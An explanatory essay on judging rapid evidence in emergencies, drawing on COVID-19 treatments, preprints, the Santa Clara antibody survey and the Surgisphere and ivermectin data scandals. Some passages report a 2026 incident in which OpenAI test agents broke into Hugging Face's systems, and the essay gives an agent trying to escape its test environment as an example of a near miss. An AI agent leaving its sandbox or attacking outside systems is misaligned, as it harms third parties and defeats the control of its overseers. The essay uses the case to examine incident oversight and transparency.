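# Rapid evidence in a crisis: what AI incident analysis can learn from the pandemic and other emergencies

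## What rapid evidence is and how to judge it

Rapid evidence is research produced during an emergency, quickly enough to inform decisions while the emergency lasts. Research usually takes many months to go from a question to a published answer, and an epidemic can be over by then. So doctors, officials and engineers work from early evidence, such as small studies, first counts, laboratory findings or a company's own account of what went wrong. Some of this evidence turns out to be wrong after many people have acted on it.

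In March 2020 doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, and many tried hydroxychloroquine, an old malaria drug. On 28 March the US Food and Drug Administration, which licenses medicines, authorised emergency use of it and a close relative, chloroquine, in hospitals. The evidence was thin. The FDA (2020) later set it out in a memo: laboratory tests in which the drugs acted against the virus, a brief report on 100 patients in China with an unspecified comparison group, and a French survey of 20 patients that linked the drug to falling virus levels over six days. Hospitals drew very different conclusions from this evidence. Bradley, Emmons-Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Repeated cross-sectional analysis of hydroxychloroquine deimplementation in the AHA COVID-19 CVD Registry*, found that 55.2% of COVID-19 patients at 85 US hospitals got hydroxychloroquine in March and April, but some hospitals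 gave it to none of these patients and others to all of them.

A large British trial called RECOVERY settled the matter for hospital patients. The review *Current COVID-19 treatments* reports that 27.0% of the 1,561 patients on the drug died within 28 days, compared with 25.0% of the 3,155 on usual care. The difference could be due to chance, but the result makes the large benefit that doctors had hoped for very unlikely. The FDA revoked the drug's authorisation on 15 June, eleven weeks after granting it.

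Officials in Washington had a different difficulty in the summer of 2026, when they lacked information about an AI security incident. On 16 July Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that what looked like an autonomous AI agent (a program that carries out many-step tasks on its own) had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, confirmed that its own models had done it during a test. When Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) appeared on 24 July, neither company had given the exact date of the attack. The two leaders of the House cybersecurity subcommittee asked for a briefing in a letter published by House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026), and CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had also asked for information. On 10 August, 29 members of the U.S. House of Representatives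 (2026) sent OpenAI 23 questions, including why the agent had acquired the objective of breaking into Hugging Face (question 12).

The doctors could, at least in principle, answer their question by comparing patients, and any large group of hospitals could have done the same. The officials couldn't answer theirs because OpenAI held the records, and waiting would not have given them access.

### Basic terms

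Most papers go through peer review, in which independent experts assess a paper before a journal publishes it. A preprint is a paper posted publicly before peer review, which may follow later or not at all. Johansson, Reich and colleagues (2018), in *Preprints*, point out that peer review has its own problems with bias and speed, and that in an outbreak the best-qualified reviewers are busy with urgent research. The risk with preprints is that journalists and the public mistake them for peer-reviewed work.

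Doctors do not always wait for journals to publish evidence before they change treatment. The first peer-reviewed randomized trial of hydroxychloroquine came out on 14 May 2020. Bradley and colleagues link such trials to the collapse in the drug's use, which fell to 4.8% of patients in May and June, but the timing doesn't quite fit. If doctors had kept prescribing at their March and April rate until 14 May and then stopped completely, about 12% of the May and June patients would still have received the drug, assuming a steady flow of admissions. Much of the fall therefore probably came earlier, because of weaker evidence or worry about side effects.

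In a randomised trial, chance decides which patients get a treatment. With enough patients, the groups resemble each other in everything else, including things nobody thought to measure. Comparisons without random assignment can easily mislead. In the hospitals that Bradley and colleagues studied, doctors had mostly given hydroxychloroquine to sicker people: 81.6% of those who got it had signs of lung disease, against 61.7% of the others. This imbalance makes the drug look harmful in the raw figures, where 20.3% of the patients who got it died, against 13.6% of those who did not. RECOVERY, which randomly assigned treatment in a different set of patients, found a gap of two percentage points, compared with nearly seven in the raw hospital figures.

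The easiest way to find side effects and other harms is passive reporting, which means collecting the events that people choose to report. For example, a doctor might write to a regulator about a patient who developed an abnormal heartbeat after taking a new drug, but the regulator won't learn about cases that other doctors don't report. Active surveillance means searching the complete records of a known population for such events. It takes more work, but it provides a denominator, which is the number of people, doses, uses or hours in which the event could have occurred. The denominator matters because forty reports of heart trouble are alarming after a thousand prescriptions but may be unremarkable after ten million.

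Broadly, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm, though organisations define the term differently. A near miss is an event that could have become an incident but did not, such as when an agent tries to leave its test environment and a firewall stops it. A failure report, often called a post-mortem, is an account written after the event of what an AI system did, why, and what its operators changed.

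### Delay against error

Acting early risks error, but waiting leaves people without help for longer. In an example with invented numbers, doctors could give a new drug to 10,000 patients a week. There is a 60% chance that it prevents 200 deaths a week and a 40% chance that it causes 100.

Treating everyone at once saves 0.6 × 200 − 0.4 × 100 = 80 lives a week on average. If the doctors instead wait two weeks to find out for certain whether the drug works, they lose the 160 lives that treating at once would have saved on average. They then use the drug only if it works, which saves 0.6 × 200 = 120 lives a week on average, 40 more than treating everyone without knowing. After four weeks of this, the extra lives saved equal the 160 lost by waiting. If the epidemic ends sooner, waiting was the worse choice.

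The doctors could also treat half of the patients, chosen by lot, and compare them with the rest. If two weeks of this are enough to settle the question, the totals look like this:

| Expected lives saved by the end of | Week 2 | Week 4 | Week 6 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone at once | 160 | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| Wait two weeks, then decide | 0 | 240 | 480 | 960 |
| Treat half by lot for two weeks, then decide | 80 | 320 | 560 | 1,040 |

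Treating while comparing beats waiting throughout, and it overtakes treating everyone after week 4.

The result depends heavily on the 60% chance that the drug works. If the chance were 90%, treating everyone would save 170 lives a week, and knowing for certain whether the drug works would save only 10 more, so it would take another 34 weeks to make up for a two-week wait. Below one chance in three, the drug does more harm than good on average, and nobody should give it to everyone untested.

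In a real emergency, doctors have to estimate that probability from the early evidence, and if that evidence is biased, the calculation starts from a wrong number. The laboratory case for hydroxychloroquine went wrong in this way. In May 2020 the FDA's reviewers went back to the papers behind the authorisation and concluded that the papers had compared the wrong concentrations, an error the reviewers could have found without any new patient data. At the suggested doses, the amount of free drug in the lungs would stay well below what had worked against the virus in a dish, and a dose high enough to reach that level would be toxic.

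Acting at once can also make it harder to learn, though the example assumes it does not. According to the same memo, by late March 2020 widespread prescribing was already making it hard to keep enough of the drug for clinical trials.

Angus (2020), in *Optimizing the Trade-off Between Learning and Doing in a Pandemic*, argued that "treat or test" is nearly always a false choice and that a blend does best. He acknowledged that doctors resist this because the patient in front of them is vivid, while the value of knowing sooner feels remote and like someone else's job. Hospitals and research institutions also have separate funding and procedures, so enrolling a patient takes a doctor many more steps than simply ordering the drug. A rush of trials can also be wasteful. The philosopher Alex London and the bioethicist Jonathan Kimmelman, whom *Back to WHAT?* quotes, counted more than 18 registered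 North American trials of hydroxychloroquine in 2020, with over 75,000 planned patients in total, all testing nearly the same idea and competing for recruits.

OpenAI faced a similar choice after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview published on 28 July 2026 that the company had "paused training". The members of Congress wanted to know whether training had resumed and, if so, on what basis OpenAI had judged that safe. Outsiders had very little evidence with which to weigh the options.

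### Before 2020

Scientists had faced this problem before. Xing, Hejblum and colleagues (2010), in *Anatomy of the Epidemiological Literature on the 2003 SARS Outbreaks*, traced the epidemiology papers on SARS, a severe respiratory disease, in Hong Kong and Toronto. By the end of the epidemic in July 2003, researchers had submitted 22% of the papers and journals had published 7%. Journals sped up by months for papers submitted during the epidemic, but researchers submitted most papers later. Public health bulletins did better, publishing 20 of 29 reports in time. The record was mixed in the West African Ebola epidemic of 2014–2015. According to Modjarrad, Moorthy and colleagues (2016), in *Developing Global Norms for Sharing Data and Results during Public Health Emergencies*, some teams released virus genomes within days and vaccine researchers on three continents pooled their data, but early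 case data were shared slowly. Treatment research did worse. *Adaptive platform trials using multi-arm, multi-stage protocols* cites a US National Academies review which found that small trials, and "compassionate use" of unproven drugs outside trials, gave no answers to guide care. In September 2015 the World Health Organization brought researchers, journals, funders and governments to Geneva, where they agreed that sharing should be the default and that anyone who withheld data should have to explain why. In February 2016, during the Zika epidemic, research organizations issued a joint statement, published by the Academy of Medical Sciences as *Global scientific statement on Zika*, with 33 signatories as of 10 February, and by Wellcome as *Statement on data sharing in public health emergencies*. Journals promised that posting data or a preprint would not count against a later paper, and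 funders promised to require researchers to set up ways of sharing interim and final data quickly.

The statement set no deadline and no penalty, and its effect is hard to find. Johansson and colleagues counted 174 Zika preprints against 75 for Ebola. Those that later appeared in a journal had typically been public for about 150 days by then, which is a very long time in an outbreak. But fewer than 5% of the journal papers on the two diseases had a preprint at all. The share was higher at publishers that had signed the statement than at those that had not (7.8% against 1.7%), but it had been higher before the statement too. Writing for the editors of *PLOS Medicine* in *Preprints in medical research*, Peiperl (2018) called the findings "gratifying progress" since SARS, which is generous. Littler, Boon and colleagues (2017) were blunter in *Progress in promoting data sharing in public health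 emergencies*, writing that researchers had little incentive to share, lacked suitable repositories, and risked their reputations if early results proved wrong. Research funders and journals renewed the commitment anyway. GloPID-R's *Statement on Sharing research findings and data relevant to the Ebola outbreak* applied it to an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and an update for COVID-19 on 31 January 2020 drew 117 signatories, according to *Radical collaboration during a global health emergency*.

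### Five questions to ask of a rapid result

Five questions are a better guide than speed alone to whether a result deserves trust. They overlap with the conditions London and Kimmelman set for trials in a crisis, but they also apply to a death count or a company's failure report.

1. Who could see the raw data? These are the individual records behind a result, such as patient rows. For an AI agent they are its transcripts, which record its actions and, where the company keeps it, its written reasoning. Without them an outsider can only check whether a summary is consistent with itself. OpenAI had not released its logs by 2 September 2026, when Casar (2026), the congressman who led the August letter, complained about it. The three investigators behind METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) did get access, but by Casar's account for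 six days, under supervision, and without all of the models' output.

2. Did the researchers fix their method beforehand? Someone who tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, with the usual 5% threshold for each, has a 64% chance of finding at least one "effect". Naming the outcome in advance closes that route. People who investigate accidents can't plan for the particular accident, but they can settle early which records to keep and what they will ask of them.

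3. Is there a denominator? The members of Congress asked OpenAI roughly how many times its models had reached the open internet from a test without permission. That count would need the number of test runs beside it before anyone could tell a rare fault from a habit.

4. Who could check the result and correct it? The FDA reopened its own decision and reversed it within a season. In the Hugging Face case the early picture was of one or two agents. In late August, Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported the outside investigators' figure, and anyone who had drawn lessons in July had drawn them from a number several hundred times too small.

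5. What did the producers stand to gain or lose? At the Geneva meeting, researchers worried that others would publish from their data without giving them credit, and participants complained that negative results tend to stay in the drawer. A company that investigates its own product has customers, regulators and possible lawsuits to think about. Its critics have interests too. Casar called the outside investigators "hand-picked" while pressing for hearings and new federal rules, and his description needs checking as much as OpenAI's does.

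## Preprints during COVID-19

Researchers posted few preprints during the Ebola and Zika epidemics, despite promises from funders and journals, but they posted thousands during the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. In *The evolving role of preprints in the dissemination of COVID-19 research*, Fraser, Brierley and colleagues (2021) counted 10,232 COVID-19 preprints in the first ten months of that year on bioRxiv and medRxiv, two of the most popular servers for biology and medicine.

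Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a research institute in New York, launched bioRxiv in 2013 and for years kept clinical research off it. *The Story behind the Science*, a history by one of the co-founders, explains that clinical papers seemed too risky because people could act on them. The laboratory opened medRxiv for such papers in June 2019 with Yale University and the publisher BMJ. medRxiv's screeners had about half a year of practice before the pandemic.

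### From upload to withdrawal

The preprint servers bioRxiv and medRxiv screen complete manuscripts before posting them. According to Editage's *The role of preprints in aiding the speedy dissemination of COVID-19 research*, a summary by a company that sells services to authors, bioRxiv relies mainly on senior scientists for screening and medRxiv on health professionals. Both check for plagiarism and basic scientific value. medRxiv also looks for ethics approval, trial registration, patient consent and a conflict-of-interest statement, and it rejects reports on single patients and treatments proposed from computer modelling alone.

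Screeners at both servers also look for unfounded medical claims. *Systematic examination of preprint platforms* covered 44 platforms and found only one other, Research Square, that did so. In May 2020 Caixin's *Preprint Platforms Tighten Rules to Deter Bad Coronavirus Research* reported that both servers had become stricter after some authors drew outlandish conclusions. But screening is not peer review, because a screener can see that a trial has a registration number without finding out whether its authors analysed the data properly.

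If the paper passes, the server posts it with a date and a permanent identifier that other researchers can cite. *Guidelines Are Urgently Needed for the Use of Preprints* reports a wait of about two days for bioRxiv and four to five for medRxiv, compared with an average of 60 days for the fast-track peer review that many journals introduced for COVID-19.

From mid-March 2020, both servers displayed a banner explaining that preprints are not conclusive and that journalists should not report them as established. medRxiv papers also carry a note that they "should not be used to guide clinical practice". This advice is hard to apply to drug trials in an epidemic, because they are run to guide practice.

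Authors can post a corrected version later, though Fraser and colleagues found that most preprints only ever had one version. Anyone can comment under a paper, but only 15.9% of the COVID-19 preprints and 3.1% of the others received any comments. Authors can also withdraw a paper, but *Guidelines Are Urgently Needed* reports that preprint servers handle withdrawals inconsistently. Some delete the paper, which leaves people who cited it with nothing to check. Others keep it and add a notice, but the notice may not appear on earlier versions or give a reason.

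### Who posted and who read

By the end of October 2020, researchers had produced over 125,000 publications on COVID-19. About a quarter were preprints, down from 35% at the end of April. Fraser and colleagues report that 85% of the corresponding authors of COVID-19 preprints on the two servers were posting there for the first time, compared with 69% for other subjects. COVID-19 preprints were also shorter, with a median of 3,965 words on bioRxiv, compared with 5,427 for other preprints there.

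The bigger change was in readership. At the start of the year, people downloaded COVID-19 preprints at 27 times the rate of others. News outlets covered 28.7% of COVID-19 preprints and 1.0% of others. The World Health Organization, the European disease control agency and the UK Parliament's science office cited at least one preprint in 52 of 81 policy documents on COVID-19, though preprints usually made up less than a fifth of the references.

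Scientists and the public paid attention to different papers. The most cited preprints mostly described the virus, its entry into cells and its early spread. The most shared preprint on Twitter, a survey of antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, had serious faults, as did the fourth most shared, which linked the virus to HIV.

### How much preprints changed on publication

One way to judge preprints is to compare them with the versions that journals later publish. In *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic*, Brierley, Nanni and colleagues (2022) did this for COVID-19 preprints from bioRxiv and medRxiv that journals had published by 30 April 2020, and for a similar set on other subjects. After exclusions, they had 184 pairs of preprints and published papers, 87 of them on COVID-19. Four annotators marked every meaningful change between the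 abstract of the preprint's first version and the journal abstract, and graded how much it altered the conclusions.

A main conclusion changed in 15 of the COVID-19 papers (17.2%) and 7 of the others (7.2%). Because these counts are small, the gap between the percentages is uncertain. The journal version contradicted the preprint in only one of the 184 pairs. More often, authors added results, enlarged the sample or softened the wording.

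However, only 4.0% of the COVID-19 preprints posted by then had reached a journal, and those in the sample had typically done so within 19 days. Brierley and colleagues point out that these papers may not resemble papers that took longer to publish. They also can't say how much of the change was due to peer review, because some authors post a preprint after reviewers have commented, and others revise on their own.

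There is better evidence on treatment trials. A team whose reviews fed into World Health Organization guidelines searched for every randomised trial of a COVID-19 drug or preventive treatment up to 3 August 2021 and found 356. Of these, 181 had appeared only in journals, 101 only as preprints, and 74 as preprints first and then in journals. The team compared the methods and results in the 74 pairs and found at least one discrepancy in 42, though most discrepancies were small. Some journal versions explained the randomisation better, and others reported more deaths because the trial had run longer. The overall rating for risk of bias differed between the preprint and the journal version in only one trial.

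The team then asked whether preprints would have changed the advice to doctors. For eight uses of drugs, it pooled the trials at several dates, once with the unpublished preprints and once without, making 60 comparisons. The two versions agreed in 58 of them on whether the drug helped, harmed or made no appreciable difference. Including preprints changed the team's confidence in the evidence in nine comparisons, and in six of those by enough that it could have affected a decision.

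Adding preprints sometimes strengthened the evidence and sometimes made it less clear. Six months after the first trial of interleukin-6 blockers, which dampen inflammation, the journal articles alone gave low-certainty evidence that the drugs reduced deaths. Preprints raised this to moderate certainty, so a guideline panel that ignored them would have had a weaker case for a useful treatment. For steroids, after one month, a single published trial of 5,418 patients suggested that 43 fewer patients per 1,000 would need a ventilator. Adding a preprint with 54 patients changed the pooled estimate to about one more per 1,000, with a very wide margin of error. The small trial had this much influence because the pooling method allows for real differences between trials, and when two trials disagree it gives the small one much more weight than its size would suggest.

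*Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* also found that conclusions rarely changed between preprint and journal publication. It followed 152 trial preprints from 2021. Journals published 119 of them, and the main conclusion changed in two.

That leaves 33 preprints with no journal version to compare. If all 33 had reached false conclusions, the share with a bad conclusion would be 35 of 152, or 23%, instead of the 2% found among the published pairs. The comparison can't rule this out, though nobody thinks the share is that high. The evidence on these unpublished preprints is mixed. Scimex's *Most COVID-19 trial preprints were eventually published*, a summary of the same study, reports that small trials and those at high risk of bias were less likely to reach a journal. *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*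 found the published and unpublished trials generally similar.

Agreement between a preprint and its journal article doesn't show that either is true. The trial is already over when the journal receives the report, so reviewers can improve the report but not the design. They also seldom see the raw data, so the two versions can match perfectly even if someone made up the patients.

### The HIV-inserts preprint

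On 31 January 2020, a team of Indian researchers posted a paper on bioRxiv about the spike protein, which the new coronavirus uses to enter cells. They had found four short stretches of the protein that were missing from related viruses and resembled parts of HIV. They called the resemblance "unlikely to be fortuitous in nature", which many readers took to mean that someone had engineered the virus.

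Short stretches of protein often match by chance. Some of the stretches that matched HIV were only six amino acids long. Proteins use 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20⁶, or 64 million, possible stretches of that length. In a database of a billion amino acids in random order, any given stretch would appear about 16 times. Real proteins are not random, but this calculation shows why a match with HIV meant so little, and why the researchers should have checked how many other organisms matched too.

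Scientists made such objections at once, on Twitter and in the comments under the paper, which eventually numbered 129. The authors withdrew it after two days. This corrected the scientific record very quickly but did much less for the public. Undark's *In the Race to Crack Covid-19, Scientists Bypass Peer Review* (2020) reported two months later that over 17,800 Twitter users had mentioned the paper, including the scientists attacking it. The original stayed online, and according to Coda Story the Nobel laureate Luc Montagnier cited it repeatedly to support a theory that Chinese scientists had made the virus while working on an HIV vaccine.

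bioRxiv's screeners were supposed to catch unfounded medical claims. This one was about the origin of a virus and not about a treatment, and it took some knowledge of sequence searches to see what was wrong with it.

### The Santa Clara antibody survey

The error in the Santa Clara paper was harder to see. In April 2020 nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without being tested, so nobody knew how deadly it was. In *COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California*, Bendavid, Mulaney and colleagues (2020) tried to find out. On 3 and 4 April they tested 3,330 people, recruited through Facebook advertisements, for antibodies that show a past infection. Fifty (1.5%) tested positive.

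They posted the results on medRxiv on 17 April, estimating that between 48,000 and 81,000 people in the county had been infected, 50 to 85 times the number of confirmed cases. This implied that the virus killed only 0.12% to 0.2% of the people it infected, a very low figure at a time when governments were closing schools and businesses to slow its spread.

The study's estimate depended almost entirely on how often the test gave a positive result for someone who had never had the virus. The manufacturer had tried it on 371 blood samples known to be negative, and two came out positive. The Stanford team tried 30 more and got no positives, which made 2 false positives in 401, or 0.5%. At that rate, 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 17 positives, so most of the study's 50 positives would be real.

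But two false positives are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If the true rate were 1.8%, the laboratories would have expected about seven false positives in 401 samples, and would have seen two or fewer about 2.5% of the time. That is the conventional cut-off for the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, so 1.8% is roughly the highest rate compatible with the data. (The preprint's upper limit is 1.7%.) At 1.8%, 3,330 uninfected people would produce about 60 positives, more than the survey found.

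To correct for test errors, subtract the false-positive rate from the share who tested positive, then divide by the share of infected people the test detects minus the same false-positive rate. The preprint's combined data put detection at 80.3%. With a false-positive rate of 0.5%, the estimate is (1.5 − 0.5) ÷ (80.3 − 0.5), or about 1.3% of people infected. Other false-positive rates give very different answers:

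| False-positive rate | Positives expected if none of the 3,330 had been infected | Estimated share infected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3 | 1.7% |
| 0.5% | 17 | 1.3% |
| 1.0% | 33 | 0.6% |
| 1.5% | 50 | 0% |
| 1.8% | 60 | below zero |

The statistician Andrew Gelman told The Stanford Daily that the true figure was obviously not zero, but that "the data are consistent with zero".

The headline figures were higher than those in the table because the team had also reweighted the sample. White women had volunteered in large numbers and Hispanic residents had not, so each Hispanic volunteer counted for more. Reweighting nearly doubled the raw figure, from 1.5% to 2.8%. It also made the result depend more on a few people, which should have widened the margins of error. When the team allowed for members of the same household resembling each other, the interval around 2.8% ran from 1.45% to 4.16%.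 Correcting for test errors adds further uncertainty, yet the published interval after that correction was narrower, from 2.0% to 3.5%. A careful reader could have spotted this from the results section alone. Chance's *Assessing Evidence vs. Truth in the Coronavirus Pandemic* confirms that the intervals were wrong and says this became clear within a week of posting.

Critics also questioned whether the volunteers were representative. People who suspected they had already had COVID-19 had a good reason to want a free antibody test, and reweighting the sample by sex, race and postcode would not correct for this.

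The Stanford team answered with a revised version that drew on more tests of the kit. These raised the number of known negatives from 401 to 3,324, and the team put the upper limit on the false-positive rate at 0.8%. Even at that rate, about 27 of the 50 positives would be false, so false positives could no longer explain them all. The team also corrected the manufacturer's count of false positives from two to three and replaced "is much more widespread" with "may be much more widespread". The central estimate stayed at 2.8%, but the recalculated interval ran from 1.3% to 4.7%, or 25,000 to 91,000 people.

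This did not settle the matter, because the new total came from 13 separate sets of samples, and a test may perform differently from one set to the next. Gelman introduced a method that allows for this variation, developed with Bob Carpenter, in *OK, here's a hierarchical Bayesian analysis for the Santa Clara study* (2020). Bennett and Steyvers had already posted a reanalysis, *Estimating COVID-19 Antibody Seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2020), with all its data and code on 29 April, twelve days after the original. *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus* cites two reanalyses with ranges of 0.27% to 3.21% and 0% to 2.1%.

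Independent data suggested an even lower infection rate. *SARS-CoV-2 seroprevalence and neutralizing activity in donor and patient blood* reports antibodies in one of 1,000 blood donors (0.1%) and one of 387 hospital patients (0.26%) in the San Francisco Bay Area in early April. Neither group is typical of the public, but these results are hard to reconcile with an infection rate of 2.8%. The survey's conclusion that the county had missed many infections was probably right, since confirmed cases came to only 0.05% of residents, but the evidence for how many was much weaker. If the real number was a quarter of the survey's estimate, the fatality rate was four times the survey's figure.

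### Misinformation, speed and correction

Critics said that preprints spread misinformation, and that is a fair criticism of these two papers. Fraser and colleagues counted 26,763 tweets and 434 news articles about the Santa Clara preprint. They also found many hashtags from conspiracy movements, and some openly xenophobic ones, in tweets about the 100 most tweeted COVID-19 preprints. The warning banner was already up when the Santa Clara preprint appeared, but it evidently didn't stop reporters from covering it.

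Waiting for journals would have had drawbacks too. The team that collected drug trials found that half of the preprints had not appeared in a journal after six months, and a third still had not after a year. Doctors first read the full results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that reduced deaths, in a preprint. Journals did not reliably filter out bad research either. Two prestigious ones had to withdraw COVID-19 papers because of doubts about the underlying data.

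Preprints may even be quicker to correct than journal articles. *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* found a median of 10.5 days from posting to retraction for 12 COVID-19 preprints and 45.5 days for 14 journal articles, though I would not rely on these figures.

The samples are tiny and exclude flawed papers that were never retracted. The reported range for preprints (9 to 34 days) conflicts with the paper's statement that three bioRxiv papers were taken down within four days.

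Both failures also attracted many expert readers, which most preprints did not. The Santa Clara paper drew 582 comments on medRxiv. Reviewers at Johns Hopkins University assessed it for the Johns Hopkins Novel Coronavirus Research Compendium and concluded that the data did not support the claim of dramatic under-reporting. About 84% of COVID-19 preprints got no comments on the server, so a doctor who came across one of those had only the warning label to go on.

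Critics could correct the Santa Clara estimate quickly because the preprint included the numbers needed to check it, such as the 2 false positives in 401. If it had given only the final range, critics could still have objected to the Facebook advertisements, but they could not have shown that test errors might explain every positive result. The journal version, *COVID-19 antibody seroprevalence in Santa Clara County, California* (2021), came out in May 2021, thirteen months after the preprint and too late to affect decisions made in spring 2020.

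### The servers in 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 bioRxiv and medRxiv left Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory for a new non-profit organisation, openRxiv. Biohub's *Introducing openRxiv* lists more than 325,000 preprints and over 11 million monthly readers at the time. openRxiv has its own board of directors and a scientific and medical advisory board. It has a $16 million grant from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, the servers' main financial backer, according to a Nature report reposted in Slashdot's *Preprint Sites bioRxiv and medRxiv Launch New Era of Independence*. The servers therefore still depend heavily on one funder. In August 2025 openRxiv (2025) named Tracy Teal, who previously led the data repository Dryad, as its first chief executive.

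Screeners now also have to deal with papers written by AI. In October 2025 arXiv, the older server for physics and computer science, stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already peer-reviewed them, because language models had made such papers so quick to produce. Those papers can wait for peer review, but the same rule would defeat the purpose of a medical server in an epidemic, when new results are needed urgently. Plagiarism software helps only a little, because it looks for copied text and a language model writes new text. Asking for a trial registration or an ethics approval is more useful, because a screener can check those against records that the author does not control.

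## Fabricated data and the outsiders who found it

The Santa Clara survey tested real people, and critics could redo its analysis because the preprint gave the numbers. Critics have a harder job when a paper's patients may never have existed. In 2020 and 2021, outsiders exposed two influential sets of COVID-19 data of this kind, the first in thirteen days and the second in about eight months.

### Surgisphere

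On 22 May 2020, *The Lancet* published a study of 96,032 hospital patients with COVID-19 in 671 hospitals on six continents. It linked hydroxychloroquine and chloroquine to about 30% more deaths and to more heart rhythm problems. The records came from Surgisphere, a US company that said it extracted them automatically from hospitals' electronic systems. Its founder, Sapan Desai, was one of the paper's four authors.

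Regulators reacted quickly. In an interview published in Menzies School of Health Research's *Major research papers retracted over data controversy*, James Watson, a statistician at the Mahidol Oxford Tropical Medicine Research Unit (MORU) in Thailand, said the UK regulator had approved a trial ten days before the paper came out, then emailed the investigators within hours of publication to suspend it. The World Health Organization was testing hydroxychloroquine in Solidarity, a trial with over 400 hospitals in 35 countries. According to WHO's *Rolling updates on coronavirus disease (COVID-19)* (2020), the trial's executive group met on 23 May and paused the hydroxychloroquine arm as a precaution. France halted its trials too.

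MORU had a strong reason to read the paper closely, because it was running COPCOV, a trial of whether the two drugs prevent COVID-19 in health workers. When its researchers asked for the data, the lead author, Mandeep Mehra, replied that agreements with governments, countries and hospitals did not allow sharing. According to MORU, Watson then took his doubts to Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, while several colleagues privately examined the company and its numbers.

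*Concerns regarding the statistical analysis and data integrity* (2020), an open letter published on 28 May, listed ten problems. The study reported more deaths at five Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. For the paper's African figures to be right, hospitals working with Surgisphere would have needed to treat nearly a quarter of the continent's COVID-19 cases and record 40% of its deaths, using equipment that could detect a few seconds of abnormal heart rhythm. Average doses were 100 mg a day above the FDA's recommendation, although two thirds of the patients were in North America. The letter also objected that the paper named no hospitals or countries, even though *The Lancet* had signed the Wellcome statement on sharing data.

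The journal posted a correction the next day. The BMJ's *Covid-19* (2020) reports that the number of Australian patients fell from 609 to 63, because one hospital had supposedly listed itself under the wrong continent. The correction counted the other 546 patients under Asia, and the researchers said their findings had not changed. Watson replied that this addressed one of ten concerns.

*The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which had published another Surgisphere paper on 1 May, issued expressions of concern on 2 June. By then Desai's co-authors, some of whom had never been able to inspect the records behind their results, had asked outside reviewers to audit the database. Surgisphere cited confidentiality and refused to hand over the full dataset, its client contracts or its own audit report, so the reviewers withdrew. Mehra, Ruschitzka and Patel wrote in *Retraction—Hydroxychloroquine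 or chloroquine with or without a macrolide for treatment of COVID-19* (2020) that they could no longer vouch for the data. Both journals retracted their papers on 4 June, according to Retraction Watch's *Lancet, NEJM retract controversial COVID-19 studies based on Surgisphere data*.

The Solidarity arm restarted on 3 June, after an eleven-day pause, and stopped permanently on 17 June because randomised trials showed no reduction in deaths. The pause therefore probably did little harm to hospital patients, though nobody could have known that on 23 May.

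The paper did more damage to research on prevention. *Approval delays in multi-country COVID-19 trials* (Winters and Schilling, 2025) describes a month-long UK halt to COPCOV, a trial Schilling worked on, after which sites there and in Thailand never recovered their momentum. Over the next two years, regulators and ethics committees in more than half of the countries where the team applied kept citing the retracted paper's safety concerns. It is hard to see why committees worried for so long about data that the paper's own authors had disowned. COPCOV had planned to enrol at least 20,000 people, recruited fewer than 5,000, and published its results four years after the pandemic began. The retracted paper was only part of the trouble, since countries typically took 104 days to give a first decision.

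### Ivermectin

Surgisphere had already influenced policy on another drug. On 6 April 2020 Desai and others posted a preprint on the server SSRN about ivermectin, a drug for parasitic worms, covering patients up to 1 March. Chaccour, Brew and García-Basteiro (*Ivermectin and COVID-19*, 2020) noticed that three of the patients on ivermectin were on ventilators in African hospitals when the whole continent had confirmed two cases. They emailed the authors but were not satisfied with the answers. A second version appeared on 19 April, with patients from three continents instead of five, and a death rate of 1.4% with ivermectin against 8.5% without it.

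A white paper used this analysis to argue for putting ivermectin in Peru's treatment guidelines, and the health ministry soon recommended the drug, while admitting that evidence was lacking. Health authorities in Bolivia later distributed 350,000 doses in one city. Chaccour and his co-authors also reported a black market in Peru and alleged sales of veterinary products. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, its authors removed the preprint only after the hydroxychloroquine paper was retracted.

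Other studies had meanwhile kept interest in ivermectin alive. In November 2020, Egyptian researchers led by Ahmed Elgazzar posted a preprint on Research Square about a trial that appeared to show the drug treated and prevented COVID-19. Jack Lawrence, then a student in London, and other critics eventually got hold of the raw data. The file had a password, which Scott Alexander's *Ivermectin* (2021) reports was "1234". Some patients had apparently died before the trial began, and other entries looked like the same four patients pasted in repeatedly. Research Square withdrew the preprint in mid-July 2021.

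By then reviewers had included the trial in meta-analyses, which pool the results of several studies. *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19* shows how much this could matter. It graded four prevention trials, three of which counted infections confirmed by a test:

| Trial | Grade | Infected, ivermectin | Infected, comparison group | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elgazzar (Egypt) | Potential fraud | 2 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 0.20 |
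| Chahla (Argentina) | High risk of bias | 4 of 117 | 25 of 117 | 0.16 |
| Seet (Singapore) | Some concerns | 90 of 617 | 85 of 619, on vitamin C | 1.06 |

A risk ratio of 1 means no effect. The usual pooling method, the one that gave a small steroid trial so much weight, combines these three trials into a ratio of about 0.36, or 64% fewer infections, with a very wide margin of error. The Elgazzar trial supplies 12% of the participants but gets 28% of the weight. Removing this suspected fraud is not enough to eliminate the apparent benefit. The ratio is still 0.44, because the weak Argentine trial points the same way. Removing both leaves only the Singapore trial, with a ratio of 1.06. That trial favored ivermectin on another measure, with symptoms in 8.0% of the ivermectin group and 14.8% of the vitamin C group.

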